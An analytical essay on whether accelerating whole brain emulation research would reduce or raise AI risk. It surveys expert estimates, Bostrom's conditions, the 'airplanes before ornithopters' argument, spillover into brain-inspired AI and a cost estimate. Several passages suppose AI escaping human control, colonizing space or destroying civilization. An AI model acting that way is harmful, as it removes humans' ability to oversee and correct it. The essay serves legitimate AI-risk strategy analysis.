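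Two years later the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop on whether to accelerate emulation research. It took place after the 2011 Singularity Summit and led to a short report. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if de novo AI came first. They also thought that brain-inspired AI was likely to precede emulation. They saw considerations on both sides and treated timing as the most important tiebreaker. Pushing on emulation technology would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which seemed worse, so their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate it.

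People from much the same circle had hoped for emulation and then advised against working toward it. One of them explained that they would gladly take faithful uploads but saw no way to get them without getting dangerous brain-inspired AI first.

The 14 percent figure counts against the advice. Someone that pessimistic about de novo AI has little to lose if brain-inspired AI replaces it, since sN can't be more than 14 points lower. With sE at 0.5, the break-even ratio would be about 2.6 points of N per point of E even if brain-inspired AI meant certain disaster, and 9 if it left a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. To reach their conclusion, the participants therefore needed to assume either a very unfavorable ratio or substantial harm from an earlier arrival, and they cited timing as the deciding factor.

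The numbers are weak evidence. By the report's own account, there were "many shortcomings in the design of this expert elicitation". People who choose to spend two days on AI risk are unlikely to represent AI researchers or neuroscientists, and people who discuss a question together don't give independent answers. No one had a record of comparable events from which to estimate such probabilities. It was also unclear what counted as a "win". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI strategy, read the report and was much more pessimistic than the participants' average estimate. He wondered whether they had counted partial successes, such as an AI that fills the universe with mindless pleasure.

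Dai also asked whether the objection that emulation research brings superintelligence closer applies equally to research on de novo AI. The institute answered "Correct" and said it had already recommended this elsewhere. The tiebreaker is therefore an argument against speeding up any route to superintelligence. It gives the trustees a reason to prefer doing nothing over funding emulation, but it is much less helpful to somebody choosing between emulation and another AI project, because both bring superintelligence closer.

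Dai took the answer to mean that the workshop had not ruled out every topic within emulation. Perhaps some could advance without helping brain-inspired AI much, and he thought such topics might be easier to find in emulation than in the theory of safe AI. He had mostly stopped his own work on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, because it seemed to help dangerous AI as much as safe AI. His remarks show that the problem extends to research meant to make AI safe, which can also have a dN.

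Another participant in the discussion doubted that earlier is always worse. If a catastrophe will eventually happen anyway, bringing it forward doesn't make it more likely, and accepting an earlier date in exchange for some chance of lasting success reduces the long-run risk. He was defending theoretical work on safe AI, but his point applies equally to c. A delay is valuable only if people use the time well or can make the delay permanent.

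### When Bostrom would promote emulation

By 2014 Bostrom had worked out when a push would make sense. As *Superintelligence 27* summarizes his conditions, promoting emulation is more attractive to someone who

- is pessimistic about people solving the problem of controlling AI,
- is less concerned about brain-inspired AI, a second transition, and a world with several rival powers,
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at close to the same time by default, and
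- wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

The conditions fit the formula closely. Someone pessimistic about control will put sD low. Someone unworried by a second transition or by rival powers will put sE high, and someone unworried by brain-inspired AI will put sN near sD. The condition about timing determines how large dE can be. Bostrom notes that extra effort on emulation changes the order of arrival only if the two technologies are close, with AI slightly ahead. If emulation is already ahead, the effort only makes it arrive sooner. If AI is far ahead, the effort changes little, except perhaps to speed up brain-inspired AI.

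A conceptual breakthrough in AI could come without warning, but everyone would see emulation coming because it needs scanning facilities, image-processing software and years of work on neuron models. Bostrom concluded that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so effort spent on it would matter mainly if machine intelligence arrives fairly late. Promoting emulation could therefore suit someone who wants superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes but fears that funding AI research might produce it before anyone can control it. Bostrom thought the dates were too uncertain to give this argument much weight.

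All four conditions matter, and some are hard to meet together. People who are very pessimistic about AI often feel that way because powerful AI seems near, and if it is near, emulation probably can't arrive first. So the people with the most reason to want a faithful emulation are also the least likely to get one by promoting the research.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reaches a similar position in its profile *Whole brain emulation*. It is reasonably confident that research on how to govern emulation could be important, but isn't sure that accelerating the technology would be good overall. It thinks the work could be extremely valuable if one is pessimistic about other forms of AI and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. It adapted its considerations from Bostrom's, so its agreement with him adds little independent evidence. It also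 raises a concern that the formula leaves out. Even if emulation reduced the risk from AI, it might create sentient software, which would bring many moral problems of its own. The possibility that bad actors could run many copies of a mind in extreme suffering is enough for one critic of emulation to favor slowing the research. At the time of the profile, 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working full time on whether to promote emulation.

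### Disagreement in the reading group

Katja Grace, who studies the likely course of AI, ran the reading group behind *Superintelligence 27*. Like Bostrom, she finds it unclear whether emulation would bring a slower transition, and she sees an unusual reason to expect emulation to progress abruptly. Presumably her reason is that an almost complete emulation may be almost useless, so the last missing part would make a very large difference. An abrupt arrival would leave less time to respond and so lower sE.

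She also warned against brittle arguments, long chains of reasoning in which one weak step can overturn the conclusion. The calculation above is an example. In the starting case, raising sN from 20 to 24 percent changes the result from harmful to slightly beneficial, and nobody can estimate sN to within four points. The formula is useful for finding out what two people disagree about, but it can settle the disagreement only if their estimates of the ratio of N to E are far from the break-even point.

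A more radical disagreement came from Kenzi Amodei, whose views Grace summarized. Astronomers can detect around 10²² stars, and none of them shows any sign of a civilization that has spread through space. At least one step between a bare star and such a civilization must therefore be one that almost nothing gets past. This step is often called the Great Filter. If it is still ahead of us, something usually stops civilizations at about our stage. The cause is probably not an AI that escapes control and colonizes the universe, because we would see the AI's expansion as easily as its makers'. Amodei therefore gives more weight to other dangers, especially those that come before AI.

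She thought Bostrom was probably right that faster computer hardware is bad and disputed only some of his reasons, but her argument applies to any effort that would make machine intelligence arrive sooner. If the worst dangers come before AI, waiting is itself dangerous, and c could be small or even negative, in which case the 2011 tiebreaker would disappear. But there are good reasons to hesitate. The hard step may lie behind us, perhaps in the origin of life. One member of the group pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilization and then not spread into space, so we would detect nothing from a distance. Amodei's reasoning also implied that AI is harder to build than people think, which the progress of the past decade has made less plausible.

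### Those who would push anyway

Some people support emulation for reasons that have little to do with the world's safety. Most people alive today will be dead within a century, so a technology that could preserve them is worth some personal risk. Bostrom gives the example of a population in which 1 percent of people die each year and superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. If only the interests of people now living count, he suggests, getting superintelligence a year sooner might be worth raising that risk to 21 percent. This kind of argument can justify promoting emulation even if doing so makes the world less safe.

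Others favor promotion for safety reasons. The Foresight Institute's announcement of its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes earlier concerns that the neuroscience of emulation might boost AGI without helping safety, and says that no consensus developed. It argues that the question deserves another look because many people now expect AGI sooner. If a concerted effort could speed emulation up significantly, emulation might arrive before AGI. The announcement gives three conditions for this to be viable: AGI must not be extremely close, the speed-up must be achievable, and it must not introduce other risks or ethical problems.

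Most of the dispute is about the last condition, since the spread of results into brain-inspired AI is such a risk. There is also a tension in the motive, because earlier AGI makes protection more urgent, and so an emulation more valuable, but leaves less time to build one, which lowers dE.

At that workshop the researcher David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, presented a plan to upload human beings before 2040. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organizer called the plan "huge if true" and was surprised that so few people knew of it. It appeals partly because it offers a third option besides slowing AI down and speeding up alignment research. The institute returned to the subject in *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025), which presented brain-computer interfaces and emulation as promising ways to deal with the threat from AI.

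Another advocate of promotion argues that a world with many "digital people" would handle AI better than ours. Developers could consult a digital person more cheaply than a living one while training and checking an AI. AI would have less of an advantage over the people around it, and companies would have less reason to invest in it because digital people could do much of the same work. Society would also get used to policing computers. Digital people could be copied, robbed of their secrets or enslaved on a private server, so they would demand close supervision of any machine powerful enough to run them. That supervision would also make it harder to build or hide a dangerous AI.

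The point about policing is the most interesting, because it holds even if emulations don't outperform AI. The point about cheap advice fails if an emulation costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour. The argument about investment could go either way, as its proponent concedes. Digital people might make the economy grow so fast that AI development received more money in total, even with a smaller share.

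All of these are reasons to think that sE is high. The advocate suggested that someone found an organization to fund the research, since slow progress on emulating worms seemed to be at least partly due to a lack of money and effort. A critic accepted the benefits but rejected the recommendation, arguing that emulation before AGI is such a long shot that investing in it would mainly speed up AI. The advocate agreed that the plan would be bad if AGI were near, but did not know how near would be too near. On the danger of speeding up AI, he replied that biology had inspired a lot of early AI work but that not much seemed to have come of it recently.

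## Why might brain science produce machine intelligence before an emulation?

A push for emulation backfires if, for each point it adds to the chance of emulation, it adds too many to the chance of brain-inspired AI. Critics expect it to add a lot. Their argument often goes by the slogan "airplanes before ornithopters", an ornithopter being a machine that flies by flapping its wings, and it has three premises:

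1. Copying a whole natural mechanism is harder than building something that uses a few of its principles.
2. The knowledge needed for the copy includes those principles, and researchers will have it well before they finish the copy.
3. Other people want the principles and will use them as soon as they can.

If all three are true of the brain, emulation researchers will probably help somebody build brain-inspired AI before anyone completes an emulation.

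### Birds, bats and rubber bands

People were making the comparison by November 2007, when several of them debated by email whether emulation or some other AI would come first. Yudkowsky challenged the others to name one case in which engineers had first reproduced a useful effect by copying biology at a low level, without understanding how the effect arose. Cars don't copy the biochemistry of horses, he wrote, and sonar doesn't copy that of bats. Someone in 1880 couldn't have predicted when the first powered flight would happen, but could have guessed that the machine wouldn't have artificial tendons and muscles. Hanson (2007), in *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, admitted that he knew of no important counterexample.

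The ornithopter appears five days later in a remark by Stathis Papaioannou, quoted in Safron's (2007) *Re: answers I'd like, part 2*. Papaioannou found it hard to imagine emulating a brain molecule by molecule before copying its higher functions in some simpler way. He compared this to reproducing a bird's wings, muscles, heart and nerves "before being able to build a rubber band-powered ornithopter". His ornithopter was the crude machine that comes first, whereas in the slogan it is the faithful copy that comes last. A footnote to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, on the educational website AISafety.info, gives the later version, in which someone in 1900 with a mostly working mechanical bird could have adapted it into an airplane.

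Papaioannou's version fits the history better. In the 1870s Alphonse Pénaud and other French inventors flew flapping models driven by twisted rubber, some thirty years before the Wright brothers' powered flight of 1903. Pénaud also flew a fixed-wing model in 1871, so as toys the two designs worked about equally well. Airplanes pulled ahead when people tried to carry a pilot. They had crossed the Atlantic by 1919, whereas in 2010 a University of Toronto team kept a human-powered ornithopter in the air for only about 19 seconds. "Airplanes before artificial birds" would be a more accurate slogan, because no ornithopter copies a bird's muscles, feathers and nerves.

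It is less clear what the airplane's inventors took from birds. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers steered their gliders by twisting the wings. But Orville said much later that he couldn't think of anything they had learned first from birds, and that they had worked out a principle and then checked whether birds used it. They got the numbers for their designs by testing small metal wings in a wind tunnel.

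Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, is the closest counterpart in this history to an emulation researcher. He studied storks, published a book in 1889 on bird flight as the basis of aviation, and hoped eventually to fly by flapping. He died in a glider crash in 1896 without achieving this. But the Wrights started from his published tables of the lift that curved wings produce, before making their own measurements.

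### What the analogy can support

The history of flight is good evidence that copying a whole organism is harder than using a few of its principles. It is weaker evidence that attempts at copying speed up the alternative. If the Wrights' wind tunnel is the right comparison, engineers will reach AGI by experimenting on artificial systems, and emulation research will make little difference. Emulation research would do harm by hastening AGI only if it gave those engineers something they were missing, as Lilienthal's tables did for the Wrights. Lilienthal is one case, and the Wrights soon replaced his tables.

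The analogy also can't show that the brain has a few separable principles to find. Lift is simple enough to measure on a strip of metal. Intelligence may be similar, or it may depend on thousands of special-purpose mechanisms that do little on their own, in which case a half-finished copy would be of little use. Hanson also objected that none of Yudkowsky's examples involves reproducing the complicated outputs that a system computes from its inputs, which engineers had never seriously tried to do with a living thing.

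The flight analogy is useful for showing that the technology that is easier to imagine won't necessarily arrive first. Yudkowsky pointed out that in 1890 a mechanical bird was easier to picture than an airplane. Similarly, copying a brain cell by cell seems nearer than working out how intelligence operates because people find it easier to imagine.

### Bostrom's prediction of spillover

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expected emulation technology to pass through a crude stage that produces "a distorted human-ish mind" before it could preserve anyone's beliefs and personality. Even before that stage, he wrote, work on emulation "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

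Bostrom's reasoning depends on how little brain-inspired AI might need. Neuroscientists already knew that the brain is a neural network, that it learns from reward, and that it processes perception in layers. Perhaps only a few more principles of that kind remain to be found, and a programmer who knew them could ignore the messy biological details that an emulation also has to get right. Yet in the same article Bostrom says emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. If so, a team could in principle finish an emulation without discovering the missing principles. The two claims are consistent only if modeling the brain is likely to reveal those principles anyway, and later critics and defenders have disagreed about whether it is.

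There is less dispute about whether other people would want the brain's algorithms. In 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering made reverse-engineering the brain one of its grand challenges. A Scientific American article predicted that understanding the brain would lead to thinking devices, just as physics had led to airplanes and radios. Companies are now looking for these algorithms to use in AI. The forum discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* adds that some people will work on brain simulation and AI at different points in their careers. When simulation teams learn something new, AI teams can use a simplified version that omits most of the biology and needs far less computing power.

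### Parts of a brain

The most detailed form of the argument is in the 2026 essay that welcomes a faithful emulation but opposes the research. Its central concept is the partial brain emulation, a working model of some part or aspect of the brain that helps make people intelligent. The term also covers the methods and knowledge for building such a model. A partial emulation need not talk, think or learn. For example, a model that accurately predicted one neuron's behavior over a long period would qualify.

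This critic thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, because emulation is hard. Emulation research, by contrast, deliberately targets whatever is still missing. Many partial emulations are possible between a single neuron and a person, since a project can succeed with some cell types, brain regions or time spans and fail with others.

The essay contrasts this with a project that would be safe, in which a scanner yields no data during the first 95 percent of its development and then delivers a complete brain all at once. Nobody would have partial results to take before the end. Real instruments improve gradually, and they can measure some features of the brain routinely long before they can measure others.

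Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has collected evidence that some parts of a neuron are much harder to model than others. Some receptors let ions into a neuron as soon as a signal arrives, and these are easy to model. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) explains that others set off chains of chemical reactions that can change almost anything about the cell over almost any length of time. For example, an animal that gets sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food afterwards. Researchers traced this to two molecular changes in certain neurons. Both begin within half an hour of the taste, and one fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that recorded these neurons for a few seconds at a time might be unable to make sense of its data.

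In another of his examples, neurons in the hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronized pulses when a mother suckles her young. Explaining how the cells do this took about twenty years from the defining experiments, although the cells are unusually easy to reach and everybody knew what the model had to reproduce. The explanation involved chemicals released from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Safron had noticed a similar unevenness on a larger scale. Neuroscientists could model basic perception down to the neurons but had nothing comparable for planning and self-control.

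All this makes a complete emulation look distant, but the easy parts aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. The critic concedes that a copy with no long-term learning would be about as useful as a language model, which AI developers already have. The slow processes of learning are among the hardest to work out. Much of the early progress may therefore be harmless, and the danger would be greatest once researchers had solved learning but not the rest of what makes a person trustworthy.

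### A thousand times more mouse

Supporters of emulation reply that a sensible project would emulate a fly, then a mouse, then a monkey before attempting a human, and would compare each one with the living animal before going further. One supporter argues that this makes progress much easier to check than in AI alignment, because ordinary people can give a real mouse and an emulated mouse the same tests. If an overlooked protein turns out to matter, the team will find out long before it runs anything as intelligent as a person. An emulated mouse also would not become a superintelligence, however long it ran.

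The critic doesn't dispute the last point, but worries about what other people would do with the mouse emulation. Suppose a team publishes one that learns as well as a real mouse, and then moves on to monkeys. A mouse's cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of a mammal's learning, has roughly 14 million neurons, and a human's has roughly 16 billion. An AI company could take the model of the cortex, enlarge it a thousandfold and discard the circuits for hunger and fear. It could then train the result on text, code and business tasks with ordinary machine learning, while the emulation team was still testing its first monkey emulation.

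The enlarged cortex would be dangerous only if it kept working and beat existing AI at a reasonable cost. It could plausibly keep working, because the cortex has a broadly similar layout in mice and people. Cost is a serious obstacle, because at full biological detail a human-sized cortex would cost about as much to run as a human emulation, far more than existing AI. The company would need to remove most of the detail, which would require knowing which details matter.

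Unfortunately, a working emulation is an excellent tool for finding out which details of the brain matter for intelligence. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* points out that experiments on emulated tissue would be very cheap, so engineers could run thousands or billions of them. They could delete a receptor type from an emulated mouse, see whether it still learned its maze, and keep deleting until it failed. Milestones such as a mouse emulation would therefore make the eventual human emulation safer, but they would also give researchers pursuing other kinds of machine intelligence something to experiment on.

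The same supporter also replies that a superintelligence developed from an emulated chimpanzee would probably be kinder to us than one developed from a language model. That may be true if its builders keep the chimpanzee's whole mind, but a company that wanted a capable worker would have little reason to keep all of it.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Emulation projects will have to infer much of what they need to know about a human brain from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals for which researchers can get both a detailed map and recordings, learning how a neuron's structure predicts its behavior, and applying the result to larger brains. They cite an experiment in which the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicted its strength.

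The critic objects that strength is only one electrical property, and that the same method would have trouble with changes that unfold over hours or days. Researchers will be tempted to use machine learning to fill in whatever is missing. They could leave a component's settings unspecified and train the whole model until it performed well. Two prominent models of the fruit fly published in 2024 already work partly this way. Researchers trained one to perform a task and the other to match overall behavior.

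Training of this kind selects for any mechanism that performs the task, and most such mechanisms probably work differently from the human brain. A project might end up with a program that behaves just like a certain woman for 30 seconds and then becomes less like her, because its learning rules differ from hers. The project would have made the program more capable but no more human, and would have shown AI companies how to combine brain parts with machine learning.

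Some proposals use this method from the start. At a workshop on emulation, one group favored what it called "lo-fi uploading". A commenter on Byrnes's essay who belonged to the group describes filling a laboratory with cameras and sensors, recording real mice in it, and training a neural network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved like the real ones. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. The commenter says that strictly speaking this requires no neuroscience, though neuroscience would help researchers choose the network's design.

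The damage from gap-filling depends on what the training rewards. If a team adjusts a neuron model until it matches recordings from real neurons, each improvement brings the model closer to biology, but if the team rewards success at a task, the model may drift away from biology as it improves. The critic's objection is therefore convincing about training for task success, but much less so about matching recordings, the method Zanichelli and colleagues prefer. However, recordings from human brains will be scarce and task scores will be plentiful, so a team in a hurry will be tempted to train for task success.

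### Can anyone copy a brain without understanding it?

An emulation project that learned nothing general about the brain would have nothing for others to take. Hanson has argued for decades that a project could come close to this. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) compares emulation to porting, which means moving a program from one kind of computer to another. A programmer can port software without understanding it if she understands the language it was written in. For the brain, that language would be the behavior of individual cells. In a later talk, *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes writing an emulator that makes a new computer look like the old one, so that the old program runs on it. He also told Yudkowsky that people record music without understanding composition, and that organizations copy each other's procedures without knowing why they work.

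The recordings are a poor example because a recording only reproduces one performance, whereas an emulation has to respond to situations the original never met. Porting is a much better comparison, but Lee disputes it in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*. He says one computer can imitate another because people designed both. A chip's specification lists what an imitation must reproduce and what it can ignore, but nobody wrote a specification for the brain.

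Hanson's reply, *Signal Mappers Decouple*, takes its title from the idea that a system whose function is to process signals will keep them separate from its other internal processes. He develops the idea in his book on emulations. Evolution shaped the brain to turn inputs into outputs reliably, so most of the chemistry in a cell should have little effect on the signals. Artificial ears already let some deaf people hear, though their designers left out nearly all of the ear's biology.

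Byrnes's examples count against this. In the oxytocin neurons, the signal did not travel through the synapses at all, where researchers would normally have looked for it. He also doubts the common assumption that a few kinds of neuron make up a huge variety of circuits, which would make the neurons easier to describe than the circuits. The brain has many peculiar cells and synapses, and the number of distinct circuits can't be more than the low thousands, because some 20,000 genes have to specify them and build the rest of the body too. Describing the parts may be as much work as understanding what they are for. Without that understanding, a team whose simulation misbehaves can't tell which missing detail is to blame.

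Byrnes also argues that emulating a brain without understanding it would take far too much computing power. He says that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating the individual transistors in a chip. He concludes that any practical project has to work out the logic of the brain's algorithms.

The example is less decisive than it sounds. Hobbyists have run *Pong* on home computers by simulating its logic chips and ignoring the transistors inside them. They needed to know what each type of chip does but nothing about table tennis, which fits Hanson's description of porting. Simulating the brain's neurons and synapses with today's chips would be extremely expensive but possible. It becomes hopeless only if the model has to include molecules, so the cost argument depends on Byrnes's other evidence that molecular details matter.

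If Hanson is right that knowing how the cells behave is enough to emulate a brain, his defenders can say that a good neuron model brings AI no nearer than a good transistor model does. A perfect description of a transistor doesn't explain how a chess program chooses its moves. One supporter of emulation similarly argues that developers can read every number inside a language model, yet this has not given them a theory of intelligence. A complete simulation of a brain might be just as uninformative.

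Comparing neurons to transistors is misleading in one respect, because a transistor behaves the same way whatever program runs on it, while a neuron changes with experience. The rules for those changes may be a large part of how people learn. Byrnes suspects that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. If it does, writing down its neuron models and plasticity rules would go a long way toward writing down the algorithm, even without knowing why it works. If human intelligence depends more on particular wiring, the same rules would reveal much less. The second premise depends on which of these is true, and neuroscientists haven't settled that.

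The critic adds that AI developers don't need a theory either. A method for copying a whole brain also works for a small piece of cortex, which a company can duplicate and train without understanding it. Leaving out the learning rules wouldn't help, because a copy whose synapses can't change would be of little use.

Byrnes wishes that brain emulation would produce a file that ran a single kind, clever person and broke whenever someone tried to alter it. He expects that a successful project will instead produce readable code for the brain's learning algorithms, with one person's memories loaded into it. Other people could then run the algorithms with ten times as many neurons and a drive to maximize a share price. If emulations did arrive first, he thinks other brain-like AI would follow within a couple of years at most, unless the project kept its results secret.

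### Keeping it secret

A single well-funded project might do all the work in secret until it had a human emulation running. The critic considers this implausible, because the work would take many years and a human emulation would be by far the most complicated thing anyone had ever built. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them. Rivals could also benefit just from learning that something was possible, since they would know where to look.

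The field's small size makes secrecy harder. Schons counts only a few hundred researchers worldwide, scattered among academic laboratories. A secret project would have to hire many of them, and their colleagues would notice when they stopped publishing. The Manhattan Project had the powers of a government at war and hid the atomic bomb from the public for about three years, but Soviet spies still got the design.

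The critic allows one exception. If another group had already discovered the brain's learning algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into a dangerous AI, an emulation project would have few secrets left to leak, so a quick, closed effort to add a human connectome might be worth trying.

### Worse than nothing until it is nearly finished

It follows, according to the 2026 essay, that solving almost all of the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving anything between about 5 and 95 percent of them would be quite bad. Most projects that make real progress will stop in that range, because a program has to get far more right to be humane than to be useful. People with an unusual gene or a small brain injury can be intelligent and still treat others terribly, and an unfinished emulation would probably have many more defects.

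The invented values from the earlier calculation show what this claim requires. They gave a 50 percent chance of a good future if emulation comes first, 30 percent for de novo AI and 20 percent for brain-inspired AI. Suppose a research program has a 5 percent chance of putting emulation first and a 20 percent chance of putting brain-inspired AI first, in both cases where de novo AI would otherwise have won:

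5 × (0.5 − 0.3) + 20 × (0.2 − 0.3) = 1 − 2 = −1

If the chance of putting brain-inspired AI first is 20 percent, the program makes a good future one percentage point less likely. If that chance were 5 percent, the program would make a good future half a point more likely. So even if stopping halfway is much more common than finishing, the research does net harm only if its partial results are useful enough to change which AI comes first. The critic acknowledges that the argument could be wrong on this point, since AI developers may find partial emulations harder to use than the essay assumes, and claims no expertise in neuroscience.

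A supporter of emulation objects that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are making their systems more capable without relying on brain research. The critic answers that people want an emulation because they expect it to do something important that AI systems can't yet do. The project will probably have all or most of that ability, in a form that others can copy, before it has the whole mind. If AI systems already had the ability, there would be less to steal, but an emulation would also be less useful for keeping AI under control.

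## How much has neuroscience advanced AI, and how much would emulation research add?

If brain research can change the course of AI, there should be examples from the past eighty years. People on both sides of this question mostly cite the same examples. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that neuroscience has repeatedly given AI useful ideas and can continue to. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, went back to the original papers and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

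Part of the disagreement is over what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis et al. include psychology and the study of behavior. Emulation research would produce scans, neuron models and rules of plasticity, not psychological or behavioral findings, so the most relevant examples are those in which engineers borrowed from the brain's anatomy or physiology.

### From artificial neurons to transformers

The artificial neuron came from brain science. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts modeled a nerve cell as a unit that fires when its inputs pass a threshold, and showed that networks of such units can carry out logical operations. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which learns to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. He presented it as a model of how the brain stores information. But these models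 needed only a few facts about neurons, all known by the 1940s. Backpropagation, the method that trains today's networks by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error, came from calculus, and neuroscientists still argue about whether the brain does anything like it.

Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s, are the strongest example of AI borrowing from a specific finding in physiology. These networks slide small filters across an image to detect the same feature at every position. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that certain cells in the visual cortex of cats respond to light in one small part of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 "neocognitron" on their work, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the first practical convolutional network to read handwritten digits.

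Gershman points out that these networks contradicted the biology from the start. They assume that all the cells in a layer are shifted copies of one another, but Hubel and Wiesel's cells differed in shape and symmetry, and the regions they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. The false assumption was very useful because it reduced the number of weights. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels applied at 576 positions in a small image has only 25 weights, whereas a separate filter for each position would need 14,400. Physiology suggested the layout, but engineers made it practical by departing from what the physiologists had found.

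Temporal-difference learning deals with a different problem, which is how a program that receives a reward can tell which of its earlier actions earned it. The program keeps a prediction of future reward and corrects it at every step by

error = reward + γ × next prediction − current prediction

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If a chess program's estimate of its chances rises after a move, it can raise its estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the game to end.

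Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did much of this work, were also studying how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward. Gershman compares their papers of 1981 and 1990, which drew on largely the same animal experiments. Only the later paper uses temporal-difference learning, because Sutton worked out its logic in between. If the experiments had been enough to suggest the algorithm, it could have appeared in 1981. Psychology encouraged the work, but the striking biological finding came later, in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons fire much as if they were signalling the error in the formula.

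In experience replay, a program stores its past experiences and trains on them repeatedly. Long-Ji Lin introduced it in 1992 to get more out of experience that was hard to collect. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that the same cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired together while the rat explored and again while it slept. Hassabis et al. credit theories of memory for the use of replay in DeepMind's Atari-playing program of the 2010s. Brain research may have encouraged DeepMind to revive a method that Lin had invented without it.

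In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working on a translation program that had to compress each sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length. They let it look back at all the source words and give more weight to those that mattered for the next word of the translation. Late in the writing of their paper, Bengio suggested calling this "attention", a term from psychology. They needed no recordings from neurons to develop the method. Bahdanau later said that the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes had moved back and forth between two texts.

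The transformer, the design behind current language models, took essentially nothing from neuroscience beyond the artificial neuron. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 kept attention and dropped the word-by-word processing of earlier networks, largely so that chips could work on all the words at once. Later, in 2021, James Whittington and colleagues showed that a modified transformer develops units resembling the brain cells that track an animal's location. Gershman describes this direction of influence, from AI to neuroscience, and Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) report wide excitement among neuroscientists about using deep networks as theories of perception, thought and action.

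Gershman's explanation is that researchers can't read principles directly from data. They have to know what kind of structure to look for, and neuroscientists have usually taken that knowledge from other fields, such as information theory or statistical mechanics. If he is right, a lot of new brain data would help AI developers less than one might expect. He does see a more modest use for brain data. When neuroscientists find evidence in the brain of an algorithm that engineers have already proposed, the engineers have some reason to think they are on the right track. Emulation research could also help AI in this way, by showing developers which of their own ideas to pursue.

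### An estimate in days

The 2026 essay that priced an hour of emulation also estimates how much sooner AI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on emulation research. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the share of relevant neuroscience that the money would buy.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Share of relevant neuroscience that $100 million buys | 5% | 7% | 10% |
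| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The multiplication is correct. In the central case, 0.21 percent of 365 days is 0.77 days. But the essay labels the results "per year of AI timeline", which its own reasoning contradicts. Suppose AI of some given ability is *T* years away, neuroscience accounts for a fraction *F* of the progress toward it, and the world spends *B* dollars a year on relevant neuroscience. The grant then pays for 100 million / (*B* × *T*) of the neuroscience done in that time, so AI arrives sooner by

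*F* × *T* × 100 million / (*B* × *T*) = *F* × 100 million / *B* years

*T* cancels out, so a single grant of $100 million brings AI forward by about 0.8 days in total, however far away AI is. Giving that amount every year for ten years would bring it forward by about eight days.

*B* is uncertain. The calculation uses $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but figures elsewhere in the essay range from $0.5 billion to $4 billion. With neuroscience's share held at 3 percent, $0.5 billion gives 2.2 days and $4 billion gives about a quarter of a day.

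The 3 percent figure rests on two arguments. One is a list of twenty major innovations in deep learning. The essay finds a strong influence from neuroscience in two of them (the neural network itself and the convolutional network), a weak influence in five and none in thirteen. It concludes that neuroscience deserves perhaps 20 percent of the credit over the whole history and 5 percent over the past 15 years. Counting each weak influence as a third of a strong one roughly reproduces both figures, giving 18 percent for the full list and 5 percent for the innovations since 2011. The essay's most likely value for neuroscience's future share is zero, but its average is 3 percent because it allows for some chance of a larger contribution.

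A count like this gives the invention of neural networks the same weight as the invention of a better optimizer, even though there would have been nothing to optimize without neural networks. That matters for assigning historical credit, but it matters less for forecasting future contributions, because the artificial neuron has already been invented.

The other argument compares budgets. The world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and development, and about 2 percent as much on neuroscience that bears on computation. According to the essay, if neuroscience contributed far more than 2 percent of AI's progress, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not moving tens of billions of dollars into it. This is weak evidence, because companies can read published neuroscience for free, and a company that paid for the research would have trouble keeping the benefits to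 itself. Companies would therefore underfund it even if it were very useful.

### Does influence follow spending?

The calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation research helps AI as much as the average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. The critic who thinks emulation research does net harm would reject this, because emulation projects deliberately seek the knowledge that is still missing. A project studying how synapses change over hours might help AI ten times as much per dollar as the average, which would bring AI forward by about eight days in the central case. One that spent its money on microscopes and image storage might help less than average. The two percentages in the table don't reflect this difference.

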